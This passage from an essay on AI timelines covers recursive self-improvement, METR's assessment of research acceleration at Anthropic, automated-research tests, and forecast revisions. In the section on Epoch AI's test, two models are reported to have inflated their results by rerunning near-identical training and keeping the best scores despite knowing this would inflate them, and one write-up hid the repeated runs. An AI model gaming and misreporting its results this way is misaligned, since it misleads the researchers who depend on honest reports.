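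For forecasting, whether something new had to be invented matters more than which side can claim the result. The two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score were already in use in OpenAI's own products, so adding this "missing component" took almost no time. Leading developers do not yet use an algorithm that updates weights for years without forgetting, and developing one could take much longer.

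### Putting a date on an idea nobody has had

Developers can't schedule discoveries the way they can plan larger data centres. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own AI company, thinks the field needs discoveries next. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his view that an age of scaling ended in 2025 and an age of research began in 2026. Genewein and colleagues consider it about equally possible that current methods will continue without major obstacles until the end of the decade or reach their natural limits by then.

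Even if current methods are not enough, the missing discovery could come soon. A comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* quotes a rough guess by Kokotajlo that each year brings an 8% chance of a breakthrough, such as online learning, that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two. If that chance stayed constant, the breakthrough would have a 34% chance of arriving within five years and a 50% chance within a little over eight. There would be a 19% chance that it had still not arrived after twenty.

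Nobody knows the yearly chance of a breakthrough, and this uncertainty makes both early and late breakthroughs more likely. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 25% or 2%. The median wait is then about seven years, close to the previous case. But the probability of a breakthrough within three years rises from 22% to 32%, and the probability of waiting more than twenty years rises from 19% to 34%.

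Past breakthroughs suggest that some ideas could have worked earlier if people had tried them properly. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, has argued to Patel that someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. Patel also pointed out in 2025 that it took about two years after the launch of GPT-4 for OpenAI to release its first reasoning model, even though the method, training models on checkable mathematics and coding problems, sounds simple in hindsight. If the yearly chance of a breakthrough rose in proportion to research effort, doubling the effort would raise an 8% chance to 16% and cut the median wait from just over eight years to about four.

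However, researchers may not find the right idea even if experiments become easier to run. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman engineers of large computing systems within a few years. He thinks this will make models much easier to tinker with but won't make them "dramatically different in nature". Some researchers see serious gaps in today's models but still expect a short wait. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who took part in the September conversation, thinks models are held back by poor judgement and an inability to check themselves well enough. He still guessed that AI would surpass top human experts at all cognitive work done on a computer in three to four years.

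## Whether automated AI research would remove the obstacles

Patel and Kokotajlo both expect automated researchers to develop the abilities today's models lack. Poor sample efficiency and weak continual learning are research problems, so faster research should solve them sooner. The time saved depends on how strongly better AI speeds up AI research, and on whether an AI that excels at AI research could then learn other kinds of work.

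### The feedback loop and its strength

The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute describes the basic idea that more capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI. Recursive self-improvement is the version of this process with no human involvement. Companies have not reached it, because people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

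Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages. Better models supply more research labour, because the same chips can run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones. More labour increases research effort, which also depends on the compute available for experiments. More effort then produces better models. Davidson asks whether this loop would keep getting faster if the supply of chips stayed fixed.

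The answer depends on a number called r. Suppose that software doubles in quality when the same chips can do twice as much research. Then r is how many times software doubles for each doubling of the total research effort since the field began. If r is 2, total effort has to grow by a factor of only 1.41 for software to double once. The next doubling needs 1.41 times as much work as the last, but the AI workforce is now twice as productive, so it takes 71% as long. In general,

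length of a doubling / length of the one before = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 4.8 years | 24.6 years |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. The first row is close to the AI Futures Project's fast pattern, in which each doubling takes 70% as long as the one before. The last row is close to its slow pattern, in which each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before.

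If r stayed at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 3.4 years, which is impossible in practice. Genewein and colleagues note that growth in natural systems slows long before such a point and usually follows an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for automated AI research. Even if r is 2 today, it could therefore drop below 1 after several fast doublings.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

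The best evidence on the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw the benchmark scores of unreleased models but did not ask to try the models itself.

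METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

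Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the estimates might differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Public models alone are weaker evidence of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says they would also fit a single jump in ability when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with no lasting change in pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

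METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Taken literally, this means Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR called this estimate very uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one of them thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

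Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that the redactions cover its analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, which is more credible because METR controlled its own conclusions and, by Mowshowitz's account, had not expected to find much acceleration.

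### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have made individual researchers far more than twice as fast. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, which researchers do not speed up, so doubling the total would require better algorithms to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so speeding it up two to three times takes four to nine times the labour. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, which raises Cotra's estimate to roughly ten times.

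A tenfold speed-up of this kind would give every researcher ten days of working time per calendar day. Cotra notes that this figure agrees well with informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October.

Tadepalli thinks such figures are much too high, and so infers that AI contributed less. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

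software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, software progress would be 7^0.55, or 2.9, times as fast. Losing 91% of the experimental compute would cancel this gain. Anthropic should then prefer losing that much compute to losing its AI models, and by a similar calculation it should prefer dismissing 98% of its researchers. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both claims.

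OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using the latest models instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this implies the newer models make researchers about 1.3 times as fast and speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. He expects the true effect was slightly larger.

The survey leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and OpenAI's researchers may gain less from AI than Anthropic's do. But GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, early in the period when METR found faster progress, so it is still a reasonable baseline. The Slack polls are weaker evidence, and METR gave them little weight. Staff voted with emoji and may have been thinking of the tasks on which AI helped most. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now run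 many more of them. Counting all the setup time saved on these extra experiments would overstate AI's benefit, because nobody would have run them otherwise.

Tadepalli's other explanation for the speed-up is experimental compute. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but not in the compute used to test ideas. In Greenblatt's model, having twice as much experimental compute as the old trend predicts would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any help from AI. Tadepalli thinks it very likely that Anthropic exceeded the trend, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. In a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates that accounting for the extra experimental compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

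If AI was the reason for buying more compute, it can fairly be credited with the extra experiments that compute allowed over the past year. But a feedback loop that has to run on a fixed supply of chips can't gain experiments this way. A company that uses a quarter of its chips for experiments can double that share only twice before it has none left for anything else.

This also affects Davidson's reading of METR's results. He argues that labour grew faster than before while compute did not, and infers that extra labour can speed up progress a good deal before compute becomes a bottleneck. METR's findings support the claim about compute only for training compute. If experimental compute also grew faster than before, the past year is much weaker evidence about what labour can do alone.

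Tadepalli also points out that Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals on public benchmarks in late 2026, even though its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI's help with research now decided which company led, the company with the most help should have been pulling ahead. That company may be doing so with models it hasn't released.

Based on the public evidence, AI probably sped up Anthropic's progress, but its share of the doubling could be well below 80%. METR's redacted evidence might settle the question.

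### Tests of AI as a researcher

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that directly tested whether AI can do AI research. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a training method, with 3,000 hours on a graphics processor and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that paper's method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

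On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. It also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI accounted for this and excluded gains from outside the rules. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, although their reasoning included the point that this would inflate the results. On average, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about one and a half standard deviations better than a typical run. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeated runs. An automated research programme that built on such results would waste a lot of compute, and having a human check everything would cancel much of the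 time saved.

Newer models whose training data probably included the paper did better but still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried the same but gave up after several failed experiments. So coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. Owen and Bye still describe progress as exceptionally fast and say models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

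The test covered only one invention, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general. Owen and Bye acknowledge that AI can already do many parts of the work, including programming, creating datasets and improving results on a defined measure. Running a whole project also requires finding an idea, making it work and judging honestly whether it worked, as the models had to do in this test.

Reports from everyday work are more encouraging. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its researchers were running more experiments, and its agents were succeeding more often at increasingly complex tasks. However, OpenAI warns that research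 has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress will probably lag behind these measures.

According to figures Udinmwen reported, OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Even if they succeeded much more often at these tasks, it would still be unclear whether they could direct a research programme.

### Four brakes on the loop

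The first factor that slows progress is that ideas get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

That is compatible with a high r, even though it sounds like proof of a low one. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings of research effort, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the same four decades, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. If denser chips had designed their own successors, an r near 5 would have caused an explosion. But denser chips did not increase the number of chip designers, so the industry had to keep hiring people to maintain a steady pace.

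AI research may have a much lower r than chip design. Davidson thinks the past year slightly raised the estimate of progress per unit of effort, because some gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, came more easily than earlier ones. But a new method can make progress easy for a while without changing the longer trend.

Experiments also need compute, and how much this limits research depends on whether clever researchers can manage with fewer experiments. Suppose a project takes two weeks, one for planning and coding and one for running experiments. If AI did the planning and coding instantly but the experiments stayed the same, the project would still take a week, so research could go at most twice as fast. Under Greenblatt's formula, however, a hundredfold increase in labour would make progress 12.6 times as fast, because researchers could catch bugs before a run, test ideas on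 smaller models and drop bad ideas earlier.

Even so, the limit matters for acceleration. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the labour gives only 0.55 of a doubling in research effort when compute is fixed. A loop that would otherwise have an r of 2 has an effective r of 1.1, barely enough to accelerate. Better judgement could raise the figure again if each software improvement gave AI researchers better judgement as well as increasing their number. Davidson became more confident in this first stage of the loop than in either of the others, because a moderate rise in general ability had produced a large rise in useful research labour.

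Davidson also worries that some algorithms only help in larger models. A method might save nothing in a small model but half the compute in one a hundred times larger. Researchers who test their ideas on small models would reject it, and a company that couldn't afford the larger training run would gain nothing from it. If much past progress came from such methods, it depended on training runs getting larger, and future progress would slow if the number of chips stopped growing. Davidson counts METR's failure to find a coming bottleneck as some evidence against this.

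The last constraint is the time that physical experiments take. AI can test a new training method inside a data centre, but a new chip has to be made in a factory, which takes months, and building the factory takes years. Automated researchers can therefore improve software much faster than they can get more hardware, which makes the shortage of compute harder to overcome.

### How much faster without an explosion?

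Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself. A loop sustains itself when r is 1, so his estimate most naturally implies an r between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, the second doubling would take 16 times as long as the first. Naam still expects very fast progress compared with other technologies, because companies keep adding chips and researchers. He argues that maintaining the current pace takes exponentially more of both, and that better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing.

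Naam's essay appeared five weeks before METR's assessment, and he argued partly from the lack of any sign of runaway acceleration. A doubled pace at one company weakens that argument, though it is not runaway acceleration. An r as low as 0.1 is hard to believe if most of the doubling came from AI, but Naam may still be right if most of it came from experimental compute and hiring. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that the data are poor.

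Davidson finds an explosion more likely than he did before METR's assessment, but he is still unsure whether one will happen. He adds that full automation would make AI progress two to three times faster, even if progress never accelerated further. A problem that would take human researchers ten years would then take roughly three to five. For the missing learning methods, this speedup may affect the date more than whether r is slightly above or below 1.

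### From AI research to everything else

In the AI Futures Project's model, AI reaches the SAR milestone when it overtakes the best human AI researchers. The model treats getting from there to a TED-AI, which matches top experts in almost every field, as just another AI research problem. Under this assumption, any evidence that AI research is speeding up is also evidence that superintelligence is near. Tadepalli objects that METR's assessment provides no evidence for this assumption. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, but people with long timelines mostly expect delays in other kinds of work. Tadepalli finds such delays plausible, though he says he has not studied the question enough to take a firm position.

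The best reason to expect the step to be short is that an SAR would already have good judgement. To replace the best human researchers, it would have to choose promising directions and recognise when a result was wrong, and nobody can check such choices quickly. Developers who built an SAR would therefore have largely solved the evaluation problem in one difficult field. They would also have an enormous research workforce for the remaining problems, including developing the more efficient learning methods that Forethought relies on.

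AI research gives unusually fast feedback. Many ideas can be tried on a small model within hours, so an AI can check its judgement against thousands of experiments. Hospital managers and diplomats get no comparable feedback. An AI could therefore become an excellent judge of training methods while learning little about which treaties will last.

The length of the step also depends on how much of the remaining work can be done inside a data centre. If mastering a field took five years of research at human speed and two years of gathering data from real workplaces, automated researchers working ten times as fast would cut the total from seven years to two and a half. Working a hundred times as fast would cut it only to a little over two years, because gathering the data would still take two. In a field where two months of data were enough, the same hundredfold speed-up would cut the total to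 less than three months.

A few fields with slow feedback need not delay a TED-AI, because the AI Futures Project's test requires it to automate only 95% of remote-work jobs. If one job in fifty depends on feedback that takes years, an AI could be poor at those jobs and still pass. But if one in ten does, and the AI cannot learn the work from other people's records, no amount of progress in AI research alone would be enough for it to pass.

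## How the obstacles change forecast dates

To turn an argument about obstacles into a date, a forecaster has to estimate how capable AI is now, how capable it must become, and how fast it is improving. The rate of improvement affects the date much more than the required level of capability, which is what people argue about most.

### From a time horizon to a date

Suppose AI could replace people in most office work once it could complete a 2,000-hour task, about a year of full-time work, with 99% reliability. The best public models had a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026. In the half-life model, which assumes the same chance of failure in every hour, a 50% horizon is about 69 times as long as a 99% horizon. The 50% horizon would therefore have to grow to about 138,000 hours, an increase of about 5,100 times, or 12.3 doublings.

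The table shows how long this would take at November's pace of 3.6 months per doubling, at the older pace of 7 months, and at a much slower pace of 12 months. The last row uses the Weibull curve with a k of 0.6, the typical value for AI. On that curve, the 50% horizon is about 1,160 times as long as the 99% horizon.

| Success rate on a 2,000-hour task | Doublings | 3.6 months each | 7 months each | 12 months each |
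|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.2 | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | 6.2 years |
| 80% (half-life) | 7.8 | 2.4 years | 4.6 years | 7.8 years |
| 99% (half-life) | 12.3 | 3.7 years | 7.2 years | 12.3 years |
| 99% (Weibull) | 16.4 | 4.9 years | 9.6 years | 16.4 years |

At the current pace, raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% adds two or three years. A constant lag in other fields has a similar effect. If the horizon for office work were 100 times shorter than for software but grew equally fast, the half-life calculation would need 19 doublings, which would take 5.7 years at the current pace. A forecaster can get a delay of several decades only by expecting the trend to slow a great deal or not to carry over to other work.

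### How a small change in the trend adds decades

The slowdown could be gradual. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 20% longer than the one before, the 12.3 doublings take 12.7 years instead of 3.7. If each takes 30% longer, they take more than 24 years, and if each takes 10% less time, they take 2.2 years. These cases look almost the same at first. After three doublings, the 20% case is about two months behind the steady trend, a gap too small for METR's measurements to detect.

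The same uncertainty affects much more complex forecasts. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, examines the AI Futures Project's model, which has 33 settings. Changing the one that controls whether doublings get easier or harder could move the date when AI fully automates coding from 2028 to 2049.

The AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it already has. METR's series goes back to 2019, which would justify extrapolating it for about seven years, but the faster pace only began in 2024. The example also requires a 50% horizon equal to 69 years of one person's work, and it's hard to say what a task of that length would be.

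Very long tasks may not be a separate challenge. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a post by Ajeya Cotra, points out that teams routinely split months-long projects among several people, which wouldn't be useful for a one-hour debugging job. If every large project were a collection of two-week tasks, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. In the example, a 99% horizon of 80 hours is only 7.7 doublings away, or 2.3 years at the current pace. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months. The pieces would also need checking, because if 25 pieces were each 99% reliable, all of them would succeed only 78% of the time.

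### Slower growth in computing power

The most predictable reason for a slowdown is that developers can't keep increasing their computing power at the present rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the effect. Time horizons and the compute used for research and training had both grown at steady rates since 2019. If better algorithms come only from running more experiments, this implies that

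growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore double the time that each doubling of the horizon takes.

As a partial test, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, each trained with the same algorithms. Horizons rose with training compute at a fairly similar rate in both families, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers also made a forecast using OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. In that forecast, models can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implied.

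Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. Suppose the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months until the end of 2028 and every 7.2 months after that. AI would still reach 50% success on 2,000-hour tasks on schedule, just before the slowdown. Reaching 99% would take 5.3 years instead of 3.7 under the half-life model, and 7.7 years instead of 4.9 under the Weibull curve.

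A slowdown around 2030 is plausible. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, notes that the AI industry has grown partly by taking chip production away from phones, computers and games. By 2030 the industry is on track to use a huge share of the world's chip and memory output, leaving much less to take. The number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year.

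The link between compute and horizons is less certain. *METR Time Horizons* argues that progress now depends less on compute than people believed, because horizons began growing about twice as fast in 2024 without a matching increase in compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that research labour doesn't limit progress, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. The delays they predict therefore apply only if automated researchers add little to progress.

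### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

The AI Futures Project's model includes slower compute growth and faster research. Its first stage forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the December 2025 version, the forecaster enters the current time horizon, how fast it doubles, whether doublings get easier, and the horizon an automated coder would need. The model adds projections of compute and staff numbers, and calculates how much AI speeds up research. The second stage tracks how AI's research taste improves up to the level of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and the third continues to superintelligence.

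A computer runs the model many times with values drawn from the forecaster's ranges, which produces a spread of dates. Some of the ranges come from data, but the AI Futures Project calls the rest intuitive guesses. It also describes the model's conversion of research ability into general ability as very rough. Each forecaster then adjusts the result for what the model leaves out. Eli Lifland, for example, moved his date later because the model might contain mistakes and because it doesn't represent shortages of data separately.

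The table shows the median dates that two of the group's members gave for an automated coder.

| Forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The dates the group forecast in early 2026 were later than those it forecast when it published *AI 2027*, mostly because it had corrected its model. With Lifland's settings, the date for a slightly stronger milestone moved back by about five years, from January 2027 to December 2031. Two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. The old model had wrongly assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find, and it also contained a bug. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added a year, and so did counting the compute that experiments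 need. Revised settings added the remaining year.

New evidence then moved the forecast dates earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cites METR's revised test, strong results from new models and faster doubling of time horizons. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one.

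By August the group wanted to rely less on time horizons, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and the uplift of an automated coder at 20, and assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. He got similar dates from time horizons, uplift and the AI companies' revenue. This agreement is less reassuring because he chose the settings for all three methods, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

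The largest revision came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the model's probability of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings. METR's assessment was the main reason they forecast an SAR in 2027 and a 35% to 65% chance of a TED-AI before 2028. Their simple extrapolations put the SAR between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the model's median was February 2027.

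The February date deserves the least trust. A model that gave the observed speed-up so little chance may also be wrong in some other way, and the group could not settle on an explanation for its error. Several of the simple extrapolations also depend on Anthropic's data, so they are not independent confirmation. If Tadepalli is right that extra experimental compute explains much of Anthropic's speed-up, the revision was too large. Mowshowitz agrees with the revision's direction but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

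Kwa's simpler model is a useful check because it needs only eight settings and makes several cautious assumptions. Horizons don't grow ever faster, AI never automates all of AI research, and people remain the bottleneck on whatever it can't do. If AI can do a fraction f of the work, research labour becomes

1 / (1 − f)

times as productive. Automating half the work doubles productivity, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The model's median date for 99% automation was 2032, and Kwa thought any reasonable model would predict an SAR before 2036 unless progress hit a wall or people deliberately slowed it. METR published this in February 2026, nine months before its assessment of Anthropic. It is therefore evidence that fairly early dates don't depend on the most disputed parts of the larger model.

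### The case for several decades

In 2025, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, made one of the best-known arguments for a long wait. He expected that automating all remote work would take about two more decades. He argued that each major new ability had required an enormous increase in compute, and that such increases cannot continue for long after 2030. He also doubted that automated researchers could compensate for slower growth in compute, because they would still need experiments and data from the wider economy. His point about compute after 2030 still stands, but the rapid growth in time horizons since 2025 weakens his claim that new abilities need such large increases.

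Wiblin thinks that the disagreement between people who expect superintelligence around 2028 and those who expect it in 15 to 25 years comes mainly from four unknowns:

- how many of a human researcher's skills AI needs before it can improve itself
- whether current methods lack some crucial ability
- how far training on checkable tasks improves other work
- whether a shortage of compute would hold automated researchers back

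He shortened his own estimate by about a year in the first half of 2026, but he still saw a real chance that the transition would last until the mid-2030s.

AI's record on messy work is the best current evidence for the long view. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm that an AI agent manages. The agent hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Most new cafés run by people fail too, so the loss alone is weak evidence of AI's limits. On AA-Briefcase, a test of month-long office projects, the leading model in July met every requirement of a project only about 3% of the time. AI is clearly improving at messy work, but Wiblin knows of no test that shows whether its performance there is catching up with its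 performance on well-defined tasks. If it isn't, the table of doublings is a poor guide to most jobs.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that how fast people and organisations change will determine how soon AI transforms society. For example, a hospital may need years to reorganise around a system that already diagnoses better than its doctors. This is a good reason to expect AI's effects on society to come late, but not a reason to expect superintelligence itself to arrive late.

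### What the surveys ask

Expert surveys give some of the latest dates, but their questions often cover more than AI's abilities. In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) to estimate the chance that, before 2100, over half of the panel "will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists" (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). They then gave the year they expected this, assuming it happened at all.

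The AI had to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. It also had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile "in every primarily non-physical occupation", on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it would happen, the median expert gave a median year of 2050, and experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

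The experts' median of 2050 assumes that it happens at all, which makes them sound more optimistic than they are. If there is an 80% chance that it ever happens, and an even chance that it happens by 2050 if it does, the chance that it happens by 2050 is only 40%. Their overall median would fall between 2050 and 2065. The question also requires AI to be affordable and most of the panel to be convinced, and either could take years after the ability exists. However, it requires less skill than superintelligence does, since the AI only has to beat the 90th percentile rather than the best human.

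Questions about what a panel will agree on are also easy to misreport. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a critic found an error involving such a question, and the institute then revised its account of the panel's first results.

Survey answers about these dates are unstable. The older survey of AI researchers gave medians of 2047 and 2116, which Sarma and colleagues note were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in a survey only a year before. Some respondents estimated the probability of reaching a milestone by certain years, while others estimated the year by which that probability would reach certain levels. The two formats are equivalent, yet they produced very different dates. In December 2025, a combination of prediction markets put the median for AGI at 2030, according to the AI Futures Project.

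### How past forecasts have fared

Nobody can yet score forecasts of superintelligence, but many of the predictions behind them now have results. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027, which was the authors' most likely year rather than their median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

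Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029, instead of happening in 2027 as in the scenario. They raised the figure to about 75% in July, and the August update put it between 70% and 90%.

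OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on a standard programming benchmark was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the scenario's 85%, and AI's contribution to research was also behind schedule. For time horizons, the result depends on which prediction is used. Progress was 66% as fast as on the group's published graph, which contained an error, but 104% as fast as in a typical run of the forecasting model behind it. This is a good record for such an aggressive scenario, although the authors graded themselves, and revenue and benchmark scores are easier to predict than whether AI can do a whole job.

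Cautious forecasts of AI progress did poorly in 2026. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of LEAP's experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30%. The AI-produced proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came 14 years before the deadline. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

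Individual sceptics changed their minds too. According to Wiblin, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and expected them to need another decade. Two months later he described them as a "powerful alien tool". In 2025 ryan_greenblatt thought AI was unlikely to complete one-month tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. That forecast has not been settled. Greenblatt had also expected slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 but, writing for Redwood Research, had switched by spring 2026 to expecting decidedly faster progress.

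Forecasting is one of the clearest tests, because it takes judgement and its results can eventually be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a disagreement about when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the institute found that AI had probably matched skilled forecasters on its benchmark. A year earlier, de Neufville had doubted that language models were suited to forecasting.

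*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that, in a separate competition, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by an average of only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. In spring 2025 the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI in summer 2026, so Cowen hasn't been proved right about the best forecasters, but his estimate looks much closer than Silver's.

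Some optimistic forecasts have also been badly wrong. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010. But recently, forecasters who expected fast progress on tasks that can be scored have mostly done better than those who didn't. There is less evidence about work such as running a company or a hospital, because few forecasts about it have been specific enough to be proved wrong.

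### Combining several uncertain obstacles

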